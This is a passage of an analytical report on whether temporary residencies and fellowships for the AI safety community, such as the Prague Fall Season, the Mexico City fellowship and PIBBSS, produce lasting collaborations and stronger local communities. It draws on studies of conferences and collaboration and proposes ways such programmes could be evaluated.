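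Turnover spreads the same total amount of shared time over more pairs of people, so each pair gets less of it. In all three rows there are 595 pairs in the house at any moment, which comes to 7,140 weeks of shared time over twelve weeks. Organisers should change the guests often if one good conversation is enough to start a collaboration, and keep the same people if it takes a month of working side by side. Most of the research on short meetings concerns single conversations.

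### An evening at Harvard

The best-controlled evidence comes from an experiment at Harvard Medical School that randomised who met whom, reported in *A Field Experiment on Search Costs and the Formation of Scientific Collaborations* (Boudreau, Brady and colleagues, 2017). In November 2011 the school offered up to $800,000 in grants for new uses of medical imaging. Anyone who wanted to apply first had to attend one of three evening events early in 2012, and about 400 people did. Each evening the researchers divided the participants at random among four rooms of 28 to 43 people. For 90 minutes half the people in a room stood beside posters of their ideas while the others walked around, and then they swapped. Afterwards everybody received a booklet with all participants' contact details and posters, so people in different rooms lacked only the face-to-face meeting.

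Four weeks later, 0.28% of the pairs who had shared a room applied for a grant together, compared with 0.16% of the pairs who had been in different rooms on the same night, a 75% higher rate. Random assignment makes it hard to attribute the gap to sociable or like-minded people seeking each other out. But only nineteen pairs from the same room applied together, when about eleven would have done so anyway, and the confidence interval runs from roughly no effect to more than a doubling.

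Eight extra partnerships among 402 people is one for every fifty. The rooms held about as many people as the Mexico City office. At the Harvard rates, an evening with 35 people would produce about 0.7 extra joint applications, and an evening with 60 about two. The Harvard researchers had a shared deadline, money to compete for, and a rule that every application needed a second investigator. Residents in Prague or Mexico City had none of these, but they had weeks together instead of 90 minutes. Nobody knows which difference matters more, so the Harvard rates can't be used to forecast the results of a season.

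In the experiment, attending on the same night without sharing a room had no significant effect on whether two people applied together, even though everyone mingled over refreshments in the break. Standing at neighbouring posters had no significant effect either. Sharing a room had the strongest effect on people in the same clinical area, who made up 11 of the 19 pairs who applied together after sharing a room, but only 9 of the 33 from separate rooms. Two-thirds of all the applications included only one attendee, although attendees had just met thirty or forty possible partners.

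Other studies suggest that organisers influence who ends up working together. *Catalyzing collaborations* (Zajdela, Huynh and colleagues, 2021) found that the interactions organisers prescribed at scientific conferences determined which teams formed. *Engineering serendipity* describes a similar experiment in which sensors recorded which medical researchers talked to each other, and the research team tracked their publications for six years. Scientists who had talked wrote more papers together if their interests partly overlapped, but those from the same field cited each other much less, perhaps because they saw each other as rivals. This partly supports Epistea's decision to narrow the subjects of its second season, though people who do exactly the same work may have less to offer each other.

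### A conference that never took place

It is hard to measure a conference's effects because people who attend differ from those who stay at home. In 2012, the American Political Science Association cancelled its four-day meeting in New Orleans with less than 48 hours' notice because Hurricane Isaac was approaching. *Lost in the Storm* (Campos, Leon and McQuillin, 2018) used the cancellation to get around the problem of who chooses to attend, since the programme was already finished and listed about 4,200 people who would have been there.

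They compared these people's outcomes with those of participants in the three previous years, and used another large political science conference, which took place as usual, to allow for general trends. The cancellation cut a participant's chance of later writing a paper with someone else on the programme by 2.4 percentage points, or about 16%. The whole fall came from pairs at different institutions, apparently because colleagues didn't need the conference to work together. The chance fell most for pairs presenting under the same broad theme, although that result was weaker among those who were certain to have attended.

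The absolute loss was small. In an ordinary year only about six in 100,000 possible pairs wrote something together, and the cancellation prevented 76 partnerships out of 8.8 million possible ones. That is one lost partnership for every 55 people on the programme, close to the figure from Harvard. But the chance that a given pair would collaborate was far lower than at Harvard, because the participants worked on everything from elections to political theory. Counting possible pairs is therefore of little use unless most of the people in them have some reason to work together.

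By these figures, if the month in Mexico City had done no more than a four-day conference, its 102 participants would have formed about two extra working partnerships, at a cost of over $160,000 each. The month would have had to be ten times as productive to bring that down to about $16,000. It may well have been, since people living together have far more time to talk. The organisers also wanted more than partnerships that end in a paper.

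### A week in a college dormitory

The Gordon Research Conferences come closer to a residency. Between 80 and 150 scientists working on one topic spend a week at a remote site, usually sleeping in student rooms and eating together. There is a single programme of talks, and afternoons are free for conversation. Chai and Freeman collected the attendance lists of 15 such conferences in biology from 1992 to 1995, with 1,254 names, and compared the participants with similar biologists who had not gone.

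Chai and Freeman found that going to the conference raised the number of papers participants wrote with each other by 9.4% for those who had never worked with anyone else there, and by 19.5% for those who already had a co-author there. These percentages apply to the yearly number of joint papers plus one, so for someone starting from zero, 9.4% means about a tenth of a paper a year.

These estimates depend heavily on the method. In a simpler comparison, the increase for newcomers was more than tenfold. Chai and Freeman thought this was far too high, since people who go to conferences are often already looking for collaborators. To correct for it, they replaced actual attendance with attendance predicted from each scientist's career stage, distance from the venue and similarity to the other participants. This works only if those three things affect collaboration through attendance alone, which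 is doubtful, since young scientists and people who live near each other may collaborate more for other reasons. The 9.4% is therefore uncertain, but the gap between the two estimates suggests that counting collaborations among people who chose to come to a hub may overstate the hub's effect. Applicants to a residency who say they want collaborators would probably find some without it.

### New partners in place of old ones

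Time spent on a new collaboration could have gone to another one. Campos and colleagues found no clear fall in the total number of papers by people whose conference had been cancelled. These people wrote slightly fewer papers with others on the programme and slightly more with people outside it. Neither change was statistically significant, but the pattern is what one would expect if they found other co-authors. Chai and Freeman found that people who attended a Gordon conference did not collaborate significantly more overall afterwards.

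A hub that reports ten new collaborations has probably not added ten projects to the field, because some of them replaced projects with a colleague at home. For those, the gain is how much better the new partner is than the old one. There is some evidence of such a gain. Papers by pairs from the cancelled meeting appeared in journals ranked five places lower, on average, than papers by pairs from meetings that took place. Pairs at different institutions gained most from a meeting. A researcher in Berkeley with fifty potential co-authors within walking distance may find a partner at a residency who is hardly better than the old one. Switching partners matters more for somebody whose only colleague is a friend from the same university.

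### Meeting first and working at a distance afterwards

In the 2000s the economic geographers Peter Maskell, Harald Bathelt and Anders Malmberg described trade fairs, conventions and conferences as "temporary clusters", which do in a few days some of what a permanent cluster does all year. A firm in a permanent cluster learns from its neighbours without much effort, but it also needs partners elsewhere, and finding them and learning to trust them takes a lot of work. At a trade fair, most of an industry is in the same halls, so a visitor can compare competitors, look for suppliers and make a first approach to a possible partner, then run the partnership from home. Fairs are held regularly, so the same people can expect to see each other next year.

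In André Torre's account of temporary proximity, partners in a joint project have to be in the same place only for certain stages, such as agreeing what to do, using shared equipment or settling a dispute. A business trip covers those stages, and the partners can do the rest remotely. This works best for people who already belong to the same organisation or network, because they share habits and have reasons to keep their word.

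Epistea made much the same argument when it told people they could spend a season together and live elsewhere for the rest of the year. But the partners Torre describes already have a project and travel when the work requires it, whereas many residents arrive in Prague or Mexico City hoping to find a project. The trade fairs that Maskell, Bathelt and Malmberg describe are a closer comparison for those residents, and a fair lasts only a few days.

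Some of the best evidence that short visits help distant partners comes from research on cheaper flights. *How Do Travel Costs Shape Collaboration?* (Catalini, Fons-Rosen and Gaulé, 2020) examined what happened when a low-cost airline opened a route between two places. Southwest Airlines added many such routes between 1993 and 2012, and most of the analysis concerned chemists at American universities. After a route opened, the number of collaborations between scientists at its two ends rose by 30% to 110%. A National Bureau of Economic Research summary, *More Affordable Travel Alters Chemistry of Collaborations* (2018), gives a middle figure of about 50% and adds that the joint projects became more novel. Good scientists in weaker local environments benefited most.

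This supports the idea that people can work together at a distance if they meet now and then. It is weaker support for seasons, because a cheap route lets people visit whenever and as often as they like. Two researchers who already have a project might do better with three long weekends, timed for when they are stuck, than with ten weeks in a house. The chemists also flew within one country, so they needed no visa, unlike Malagón's Colombian students.

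Repeated contact seems to matter as well. *The Effect of Temporary Colocation on Knowledge Flows* covers scientists who served together on panels that review grant applications for the US National Institutes of Health. These scientists cited each other more often for up to ten years afterwards, and the effect grew with the number of times they had met. One meeting would have made them aware of each other's work, so this growth suggests that they gained something more from meeting again. Citing someone takes much less effort than working together, though, so the result doesn't show that the panels led to joint projects.

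A study of laboratories in Paris has the most direct evidence on what happens when people who have worked near each other move apart. During asbestos removal at the Jussieu campus, the university moved laboratories as space became free, with little regard to who wanted to be near whom. Catalini (2018), in *Microgeography and the Direction of Inventive Activity*, found that laboratories which became neighbours were about three and a half times as likely to do research together. When a later move separated them, they kept collaborating, although their research interests drifted apart. This suggests that collaborations begun during a season might continue after it, but the separated laboratories were still in the same city, and many had been neighbours for far longer than a season.

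Biology has long had gatherings that last a summer. The Marine Biological Laboratory (MBL) in Massachusetts traces a line of research on how cells organise their contents to an observation made in its 2008 physiology course. Three scientists founded a summer institute there in 2013 to pursue it, as described in MBL's *Reflecting on a Super-Productive Summer with the 'Chromatin Consortium'*. The laboratory has an interest in telling this story, and there is no comparison group. The research also depended on people returning to the same place over several years, with equipment they could use, whereas Epistea held only two seasons.

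### What a permanent cluster is worth

Economists disagree about how large a hub's full benefit is, which makes it harder to say what share a visitor gets. The best-known recent estimate for research comes from a 2021 study by Enrico Moretti, an economist at Berkeley, of American inventors and their patents from 1971 to 2007. He found that the same inventor produced more patents when working in a city with more inventors in the same field. The elasticity was 0.0676, meaning a cluster twice as large goes with about 5% more patents per inventor, and one five times as large with about 11% more.

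If that were a causal effect, and if it stopped when a person left, ten weeks in a hub five times the size of one's home community would yield about six extra days' work. A long flight and a few days of settling in would use up much of that. By this estimate, the extra productivity during a season doesn't justify attending, so the stay has to change something that lasts, such as whom a person works with or what they decide to work on.

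Even the 5% is now in doubt. Moretti had tried to show that clusters make inventors more productive, not just that productive inventors move to large clusters. In *The Effect of High-Tech Clusters on the Productivity of Top Inventors*, Wiebe (2026) checked the data and code and found that neither of the two main tests had worked as intended. One was meant to follow inventors who moved between cities, but the model didn't use the change in cluster size that came with the move. The other relied on changes in the number of inventors in other cities, but the data were not sorted by city, so the code subtracted one city's figure from another's. After correcting both errors, Wiebe found no significant effect, though he allowed that mistakes in the data about who had moved could be hiding a real one.

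The *American Economic Review*, which had published the original paper, accepted the correction as a comment. According to Wiebe's post *Moretti replication published in AER*, Coefficient Giving had hired him to extend Moretti's analysis because it was the funder's main evidence on technology clusters when making housing policy grants. He advised readers not to change their minds much about agglomeration because of Moretti's paper, and said he had ideas for fixing it.

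Moretti had reported that the benefit of a larger cluster was much the same for small clusters and large ones. Wiebe corrected the code and found that it was much greater in large clusters. If the correlation is causal at all, adding 30 people to a city with 20 would do less for each of them than the average figure implies, and a short visit to Berkeley or London would be worth more than a season somewhere new. This gives some support to the sceptics' advice to buy a plane ticket to an existing hub, but it is one uncertain result in a paper whose main claim is also uncertain.

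### From days to months

None of these studies covers a stay of one to three months. Most concern academics, and *Like stars* (Baruffaldi and Poege, 2024) makes the same point about research on learning at conferences. The studies count papers, patents, citations or grant applications, but a temporary hub may instead lead someone to change careers or start a charity, which academics with permanent posts rarely do after a conference. AI safety is also a much smaller field than political science, and its established researchers have often met already, so fewer of them would meet for the first time at a gathering.

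A temporary hub can still help people who know each other. Participants in the Gordon conferences who already had a co-author there gained more than the others, which suggests that time together also renews old partnerships. A residency that attracts the same people every year may therefore do some good, even though it seems to reach no one new.

A longer stay probably helps in a different way from a larger group. In a house of 35, half an hour with each of the other 34 people takes 17 hours, which most residents could manage within a week or two of shared meals. After that, they meet no new potential partners unless more people arrive, but they have time to try working together. The scientists at Harvard and New Orleans would have had to do that later, by email or on another trip. The Da Nang participant thought three weeks were enough to know whether you want to work with someone. If that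 is about right, a hub does most of its matching in the first month, and the second and third are worth paying for mainly if people use them to get a project under way.

Those who stay for all three months may do so for other reasons, such as cheap rent or a house they like. Their presence also helps the visitors, who need somebody to introduce them. On these assumptions, Malagón's plan for a core of long-term residents with a changing group of visitors is a sensible compromise if the core is large enough. With a core of eleven, each resident would have had about eight visitors to look after over the three months.

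The research is clearer about who should come. Among the Gordon participants, scientists in the first ten years of their careers were 64% more likely than senior ones to form collaborations with others they met there. The chemists who gained most from cheap flights were good researchers with few good colleagues nearby. Both findings suggest that the young Latin Americans and Africans whom the Mexico City and Zanzibar organisers had in mind would gain more than the well-connected visitors from Berkeley and London. But people gained from a meeting at Harvard only when they were in the same room, and according to the participant, many visitors to Mexico City were seldom in the same room as local members.

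## Whether collaborations lasted after people went home

Organisers mostly judged their programmes by what participants reported at the end, such as how satisfied they were and how many new connections they had made. Signs that a collaboration lasted come later, such as when two people from different countries publish a paper together, start an organisation, or still meet every week a year on.

The Mexico City organisers' review gives no example of a paper, job or project that came from any of the 714 connections. In the comments, a reader who helped to run another programme said that the most helpful way to judge it had been to ask what concrete actions followed from the connections. The reader asked whether the organisers knew of any such actions, but nobody answered.

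The best records come from a programme that spent part of one summer in the same house as the Prague Fall Season.

### Three summers of the PIBBSS fellowship

PIBBSS (Principles of Intelligent Behavior in Biological and Social Systems) is a fellowship of about three months that pairs researchers from fields such as neuroscience, evolutionary biology and philosophy with AI safety mentors. Each fellow has a research project. The fellowship is the closest thing to a comparison for temporary hubs because the organisers ran it in three successive summers, published an account of each, and changed how much time fellows spent together. However, the mentoring may explain many of its results.

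| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fellows | 20 | 18 | 12 |
| Time in one place | two retreats, optional stay in Prague | two retreats, six weeks at Fixed Point | opening retreat, three months at LISA in London |
| Research experience | mixed, a few with little | about three years more on average | higher again |
| Regular written reports | no | yes | yes |
| Closing symposium | no | yes | yes |
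| Lasting collaborations, by the organisers' count | 3–5 | no count | no count |

Fellows in the 2022 PIBBSS fellowship were mostly in contact remotely or at two retreats, one outside Oxford and one near Prague. They could also get help with the cost of visiting their mentor or working from a shared office in Prague. PIBBSS reported that the fellowship led to three to five long-term collaborations among fellows and mentors. This seems to be the only count of lasting collaborations that the organisers of any of these programmes have published. PIBBSS made the count less than a year after the fellowship, so "long-term" was partly a prediction.

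The organisers had also arranged many of the partnerships. If all three to five continuing collaborations were between a fellow and their assigned mentor, 15% to 25% of the twenty pairings lasted beyond the summer. That would be a respectable result for a matching scheme, but little evidence of whether collaborations last when people spend ten weeks together and choose their own partners.

PIBBSS thought that six to ten of the fellows had made interesting research progress, but conceded that too little of it was public by the end of the summer. When a reader asked why there were no links to the work, one of the organisers replied that some teams had published, some had submitted papers to academic venues and others were holding back, in some cases because a promising project had become a long-term collaboration that was still going. A count of papers from the first few months would therefore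 have missed some of the lasting collaborations.

At least one plan from that summer was carried out the next year. In its account of 2022, PIBBSS mentioned a fellow who was organising a workshop on AI risk for the 2023 conference on artificial life, a field that studies lifelike behaviour in computer models and other artificial systems. A former fellow helped lead the workshop, which PIBBSS listed among its highlights of 2023. PIBBSS had also mentioned three fellows who were writing an introduction to AI risk for physicists and biologists, but it didn't mention that project again.

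### Six weeks at Fixed Point

In 2023 all 18 fellows worked remotely for the first half of the programme, then moved to Prague for six weeks, with an office and accommodation provided. The organisers believed that being together had contributed significantly to the fellows' research and to their motivation to work on AI risk.

In the final survey, one fellow reported seriously collaborating with five people on research and two on engineering, and said none of this would have happened without PIBBSS. The fellow counted about ten new collaborators, including potential ones, and about 30 new people they felt comfortable approaching with a research question.

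That last phrase is close to the definition of a connection in the survey at the January 2023 conference in Mexico City. By that definition, this fellow would have made about thirty connections, seven of which had led to serious joint work by the end of the summer. The ratio may be higher than was typical, since the organisers chose which testimonials to publish and the fellow was in a programme built around research projects. A remote worker in Mexico City who spent the day on calls with an employer would have had fewer chances to start working with the people they met. It is not known how many of the seven partnerships were still going a year later, or how many began in Prague rather than online.

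The list of research projects gives a different impression. It shows only one joint project among the 18 fellows, by George Deane and Giles Howdle, who studied AI systems that come to regard themselves as having intentions and whether such systems might be more inclined to seek power. Each of the other projects lists only one fellow. The list does not include help with someone else's code or drafts, and it cannot account for all seven of the first fellow's partners. But if living together led many fellows to start new research with each other, that research was not yet among their main projects. This is unsurprising, because each fellow had to submit a research plan at the start, when they had met in person only at the opening retreat.

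Another fellow said Fixed Point was so good for concentration that they wrote most of a paper of more than 70 pages there in about six weeks. This helped the paper, but the benefit ended when the fellow left, and a quiet office in another city might have worked as well.

Some of the mentors' comments fit the research on conferences, in which people at different institutions gained most from meeting. One mentor was glad to work with somebody outside their own institution, which would not have been possible otherwise. Another said that their university had plenty of smart people but almost none who worked on AI alignment. A third had come to Prague for a week and would have liked to stay longer. So even in the year when all the fellows lived in Prague, at least some of the mentors were there only briefly. Those partnerships depended largely on calls and messages from the beginning, so they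 had already worked remotely, whereas residents who met in person had to do so only after they went home.

PIBBSS published its account early in 2024, a few months after the fellows had left. By then some had published relevant work, taught university courses on AI safety, joined other programmes or gone to work for organisations such as Apart and the Transformative Futures Institute. Gabriel Weil, a law professor, had moved into AI safety and published a paper on using liability law to reduce catastrophic risks from AI. Some former fellows had become research affiliates of PIBBSS, which began to host several full-time affiliates in January 2024. The organisers were surprised by how many fellows had stayed committed to the field. These are lasting changes in individual careers, but they don't show whether the fellows kept working with one another.

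### Three months in London

In 2024 the fellowship moved to LISA in London, and the fellows stayed for the full three months. In the sceptics' terms, PIBBSS had replaced a temporary hub with a long visit to a permanent one. Fellows liked working among many other people in the field, and one said it was better than working from home or from an office where nobody else worked on alignment. The organisers, who had also hired a programme director that year, reported that the cohort was better integrated with the wider AI safety community than the previous one.

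PIBBSS named six fellows whose results it thought especially clear, but only one of the six entries mentions a collaboration meant to continue. Yevgeny Liokumovich, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, was planning to keep working with researchers who study how neural networks develop during training. Among the others, Agustín Martínez Suñé had received an informal offer of a postdoctoral post at a leading university and begun to set up a scholarship programme for AI safety in Argentina, and Matthew Clarke had moved into the field from biomedical research.

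Mentors were satisfied too. Six of the eight who rated the outcome gave it 7 out of 10 or more, and eight of nine said they were at least somewhat likely to mentor again. In 2022, eight of ten had said the fellowship was at least as good a use of their time as what they would otherwise have done. The questions were different, so the answers can't be compared to tell whether mentors valued one arrangement more.

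The fellows had spent twice as long in one place as the Prague cohort, yet their main complaints were that they wanted better cohesion within the group and more structured support after the fellowship. The organisers partly blamed their decision to cut the closing retreat for lack of money, and found that a clear ending mattered more than they had expected. The office may also have contributed. At LISA, a fellow could have lunch with researchers from a dozen other projects, which is good for learning about the field but leaves less time for the other eleven fellows. At Fixed Point, the Prague cohort arrived before most of that autumn's visitors and had fewer other people to talk to. If that is the reason, a season may be better for building a close group and a permanent hub for meeting people outside it, but one request in one year's feedback is weak evidence for this.

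### Why the three years cannot settle the matter

The fellows in the table who spent more time together did better, but the extra time may not be the reason. PIBBSS was happier with the research in 2023 than in 2022, and found it closer to publication again in 2024, but the organisers changed much else between the first two summers. The average fellow in 2023 had about three years' more research experience, and people who have nearly finished a doctorate are better at finishing papers. Fellows also had to submit reports at the start, middle and end, setting out their goals, their plan and what might go wrong, and they knew they would have to present their work at a symposium, which drew about 170 people. PIBBSS attributed some of the improvement to the reports and to its own closer attention to output.

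The 2022 fellows had fewer offices and programmes they could join when they went home than later fellows did, so more fellows would probably have stayed in AI safety after 2023 even if nobody had gone to Prague.

A comparison within a single year would avoid some of these difficulties. In 2022 some fellows could have come to Prague while others stayed at home, under the same rules and organisers. PIBBSS did not say how many came or whether their projects went better. Those who came would have been the people with the time and inclination, and they may have been better at working with others to begin with. In 2023 the same people worked first apart and then together, but research usually goes faster towards a deadline, so a productive second half would be only weak evidence that the house helped.

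Fellows and mentors who mostly worked at a distance in 2022 still formed a few partnerships that the organisers expected to last. A mentor, a shared project and two retreats were sometimes enough, without months in the same place.

### What became of the Prague residents and teams

Much less is known about the people Epistea brought to Prague. When it announced the second season in May 2023, about half a year after the first, Epistea reported the number of residents and visitors and said the feedback had persuaded it to continue. It named no paper, organisation or partnership that had come out of the residency. Its announcement of the house described Fixed Point as a place where people made crucial career decisions and formed significant relationships, but also gave no example. The only person from 2022 whose later life is mentioned there is the commenter who had become a travelling researcher,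 which is a change in how one person works rather than a collaboration.

Some organisations connected with the house are evidence of a lively community in Prague, but the residents did not found them. Epistea supports PIBBSS, the Alignment of Complex Systems Research Group and the Human Aligned AI Summer School. PIBBSS held its first fellowship in the summer of 2022 and timed its second retreat that year to fall next to the summer school, so both existed before the residents arrived in September. The research group was probably also there first, since the original Prague Fall Season website advertised a newly established alignment group in the city as a reason to come.

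The lack of recorded collaborations from the 2022 season is only weak evidence that none lasted. Epistea did not ask residents for any output, and many were working remotely on projects for employers elsewhere. Two residents who began a project there and published it a year later would have had no reason to mention where they met.

Epistea expected 30 residents shortly before the 2023 residency began, but it does not seem to have published a list of the teams, their projects or what they finished, so no project can be named with confidence. These teams should have left more public results, because Epistea wanted concrete ones such as posts, papers, courses, tools or workshops. However, the rules allowed a team to end with a "major project milestone" instead of a product, and some teams may have published under their own names without mentioning the residency. Epistea's staff was also so small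 that it could easily have missed later results.

For the team format, one email to each team a year later would have been enough to find out whether its members were still working together. For the 2022 residents, Epistea would have had to write to 25 people. A funder asked to pay for another season could reasonably require this information as a condition of the grant.

Even a long list of results would not show how much the shared house contributed. The tenth AI Safety Camp ran entirely online from January to April 2025. Some of its projects became papers or led to funded follow-up research, and some participants moved into full-time AI safety work (AI Safety Camp, 2025). PIBBSS reported the same kinds of success after its summers in Prague and London. Selecting motivated people and giving them a team and a project, as the camp does, may account for much of what residential programmes achieve.

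### A study that could answer the question

To learn what a programme adds, an organiser needs to know what happened to similar people who did not take part. Organisers already have a list of such people: the applicants they narrowly rejected. In 2022, 121 people applied to PIBBSS, which set work tasks for about 60, interviewed about 40 and ended up with 20 fellows. Some of the roughly 20 people who were interviewed but did not become fellows must have been almost as strong as the weakest fellows.

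The organisers would score every interviewed candidate and write down the scores and the cut-off before sending any offers. A year later they would ask everyone near the cut-off, on both sides, the same questions. People just above and just below it should be alike in ability and ambition, so a large difference in how many had a new and active collaborator would most likely be due to the offer of a place. Candidates who turn down a place should stay in the group that received offers. Otherwise the comparison would partly be between people who wanted to come and people who had better options.

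Some rejected candidates would go to another programme. This would not spoil the study, because a funder wants to know what a residency adds to the options applicants already have.

Sample size is a bigger problem. Suppose a quarter of rejected candidates find a new lasting collaborator within a year without help. The table shows what share of admitted candidates would have to find one for a study to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level.

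| People in each group | Share of admitted candidates who would need a new collaborator |
|---|---|
| 10 | 83% |
| 20 | 68% |
| 50 | 52% |
| 100 | 44% |

A comparison of ten people just above the admission cutoff with ten just below it could detect only a very large effect. Including everyone who was interviewed would double the numbers, but it would also compare the strongest fellows with the weakest rejected candidates. PIBBSS had 50 fellows over its three summers, so even three years of pooled records, with as many rejected candidates, could only detect an effect that roughly doubled the share of people whose collaborations lasted. To detect smaller effects, several programmes would have to ask the same questions and combine their answers.

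Organisers could get a cleaner comparison by admitting the candidates they were sure about and filling the last few places at random from the borderline ones. A lottery is also fairly honest, since the ranking of borderline candidates often depends on little more than the interviewer's mood.

Either method would measure the combined effect of the stipend, mentor, deadline and house. Epistea and the Mexico City team made a narrower claim, that being in the same place at the same time leads people to work together. To test that without taking away anyone's place, organisers could ask everyone they admit to name two periods when they could come, then choose one for each person by lot. Afterwards they would compare how often people collaborated when they had been there together and when they had not.

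If the 102 participants in Mexico City had been divided in this way into two groups of 51, 2,550 pairs would have shared a period and 2,601 would not. At the rates from the Harvard evening, about seven pairs in the first set and four in the second would have started something together, a gap too small to distinguish from chance. But if a month of living together led one pair in a hundred to collaborate, the counts would be about 25 and four, a difference clear enough to see without a statistical test. However, each group would be half as large, which would weaken the density that Epistea was trying to create.

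A few questions would be enough. Before the programme, each person would list the people in the field they already worked with, so that renewed partnerships could be told apart from new ones. One year and three years later, they would name everyone they had worked with in the past three months and say what had come of it. If both partners name each other, the collaboration probably exists. It would also help to ask what they had stopped doing to make room for a new collaboration, since a new partner often replaces an old one.

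Organisers would have to work hard to get enough replies. About 40 of the 102 participants replied to the Mexico City survey. If ten of those 40 had reported a collaboration that was still active a year later, the true share among all participants could be anywhere from 10%, if nobody else had one, to 71%, if all the non-respondents did. Rejected candidates have even less reason to reply, so the organisers should pay them. Paying 40 people $50 for each of two rounds of questions would cost $4,000, a little over 1% of what the Mexico City fellowship spent.

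## Whether the host communities grew

A season or fellowship has helped its host community if, a few years later, more people live there and work on the movement's subjects than otherwise would have. The Prague organisers counted their community before the first season, but nobody seems to have repeated the count. The organisers in Mexico City and Zanzibar published no count. The remaining evidence is indirect: which groups exist in 2026, who funds them, where they meet, and whether their members mention the visitors.

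### Prague after the seasons

According to *Announcing the Prague Fall Season*, the city had about 20 full-time people working in or with organisations such as the forecasting site Metaculus, the Center for Applied Rationality and ALLFED, which studies how to feed people after a global disaster. Several of these organisations are based abroad, so the count probably included remote employees living in Prague. In the comments, a defender of the plan put the number nearer 15. A later count of 25 might therefore reflect growth or a looser definition of who counted.

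The most visible change in 2022 was the house, Fixed Point. Epistea opened it with a subsidy and by May 2023 was moving to paid membership at 880 euros a month, including lunches and snacks. That price covered only the running costs, so each desk discounted for someone who could not afford it left a shortfall. Epistea asked for a long-term funder, partly to keep helping those people.

Epistea promised to keep the house open only for 2023. The last events there with known dates are from that autumn, including the public meetup *Prague, Czech Republic ACX Meetups Everywhere Fall 2023*, and it is unclear whether the house is still open. In autumn 2025, Effective Altruism Prague ran a reading group on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue for stopping the development of superhuman AI. The second session was at the Scout Institute on the Old Town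 Square and the third at the Dharmasala teahouse, which the Prague organisers had called too small in 2022. The group might have preferred a teahouse to the house's common room for 60, but it seems more likely that the room was no longer available.

Three people had signed up for the second session and one for the third, though registration was optional and more may have come. The community still had larger events. It held a weekend retreat in the countryside that November, and a regional conference for about 300 people had taken place in May. But the sign-up numbers do not suggest that the seasons left Prague with a much busier public group.

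The research side of the community is in better shape. The Alignment of Complex Systems Research Group (ACS), which Epistea supports, studies how AI systems interact with each other and with people. An undated page from Charles University's Center for Theoretical Study lists six contributors to this work, with Jan Kulveit as coordinator. The group was new when the residents arrived in 2022 and has kept its funding since. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which recommends grants for Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn to make, supported ACS and several related projects in its 2025 round. The table's figures come from the fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025).

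| Project | Amount recommended | Part that depends on other donors giving too | Legal recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACS | $706,000 | $306,000 | Epistea |
| Live Theory | $128,000 | $70,000 | Epistea |
| Amplifying AI Safety | $30,000 | none | Epistea |
| PIBBSS | $1,014,000 | $994,000 | its own organisation |
| FABRIC, rationality camps for young people | $85,000 | $75,000 | its own organisation |

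ACS could count on $400,000 of its grant without finding other donors. *ACS is hiring*, published by ACS Research in October 2025, offered salaries of $80,000 to $300,000, so that money would pay one to five researchers for a year. The researchers could choose to work in Prague, London or the San Francisco Bay Area. A grant to a Prague group may therefore pay for someone in Berkeley, and the Prague community gains only occasional visits from that person. ACS told applicants to expect a small team and a lot of travel, not a nine-to-five job with a nice office.

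The other two projects that receive money through Epistea may not be in Prague either, since Epistea supports projects anywhere. But the season's most lasting local effect may be Epistea's ability to manage grants for other projects. When Kotíková and Kulveit rebuilt Epistea in 2022, Kotíková needed a fiscal sponsor for her projects, meaning a legal body that receives the grants and keeps the accounts. By 2025 Epistea was the intended recipient of $864,000 for three research projects. Kotíková might have built such an organisation without the season, but running the season gave her team practice in the work that had troubled it in 2022, such as invoices and reimbursements.

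Prague also still hosts the Human-Aligned AI Summer School, a four-day course on technical alignment. Its organisers scheduled the fifth for 22–25 July 2025 and were still looking for participants in late June (Human-Aligned AI Summer School, 2025). They scheduled the sixth for 13–16 July 2026 and asked people to apply early because they expected most places to go by mid-June (Human-Aligned AI Summer School, 2026). The school is older than the season, and most of its participants presumably leave when it ends, a habit Kotíková's team had set out to change.

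Some of Prague's other growth is unrelated to Epistea. In *AI Leaders*, the Czech Technical University's artificial intelligence centre (AIC) advertised six posts for senior researchers, one of them in AI safety. Its partner was prg.ai, an initiative to make Prague a European centre for AI. Older Czech organisations have also received large grants. Open Philanthropy's *FABRIC General Support* recommended $1,436,000 over two years for FABRIC's camps, more than four times what the Mexico City fellowship cost.

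### Two proposals for a workspace in Mexico City

After the Mexico City fellowship ended in January 2023, members of the local community proposed a permanent shared workspace there. In the fellowship's survey, 40% of respondents had said they would consider moving to the city if it had an established hub. Information about the proposal comes from comments that local members posted a year later, during an argument about a different office. One of them, writing in Spanish, said that the proposal had been refused, but not who refused it or why. She also recalled that an organiser of the later office had thought the local plan unworkable. Malagón added that this organiser had reviewed the plan. The organiser's published reply did not address this point, so only the local members' account is available.

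The later office, in the Condesa district, belonged to the AI Futures Fellowship, the programme at the university ITAM in early 2024. It was closer to a research school than to the earlier fellowship. The organisers wanted students and early-career researchers from anywhere in the world, with or without training in machine learning. At the start, each fellow agreed a project with a mentor, usually leading to a research report. Fellows also attended weekly meetings and seminars. The programme paid mentors $1,000 and let them work remotely.

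During the AI Futures Fellowship, the organisers asked whether other people or teams would like to share its office, especially when the fellows were not using it. Their *Coworking space in Mexico City* describes a fifth-floor room in the Haab Project building with space for about 17 people at desks or 35 at a talk. The organisers wanted to keep the room for future fellowships, and paying tenants would help them do so. They called the idea exploratory and had not worked out the funding.

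Malagón and several other local members objected. Nobody minded the fellowship using the office, and Malagón said she was glad the organisers had found a good place for it. She worried about what would happen if the office became the shared workspace for everyone in Mexico who worked on AI safety or effective altruism. These people needed a shared workspace, few foreign visitors would look for another, and a post on the movement's own forum was bound to attract them. She also said that when she had asked about the building in November, she was told there was no room.

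The organiser who replied was one of two main staff members, both from Colombia, and most of the ITAM colleagues who had worked closely with them were Mexican. She said that community building was outside the scope of a university programme about AI, that many of its fellows did not belong to the movement, and that she would be happy to see others build up the local community. The Spanish-speaking commenter found this hard to reconcile with what she had heard, since some participants called the office the movement's hub in Mexico and acquaintances of hers at the university did not know that the programme existed. She asked why even people close to the core team were unsure of its scope. The 2022 fellowship had the same problem, as its participants and organisers disagreed about whether its purpose was to help Mexicans.

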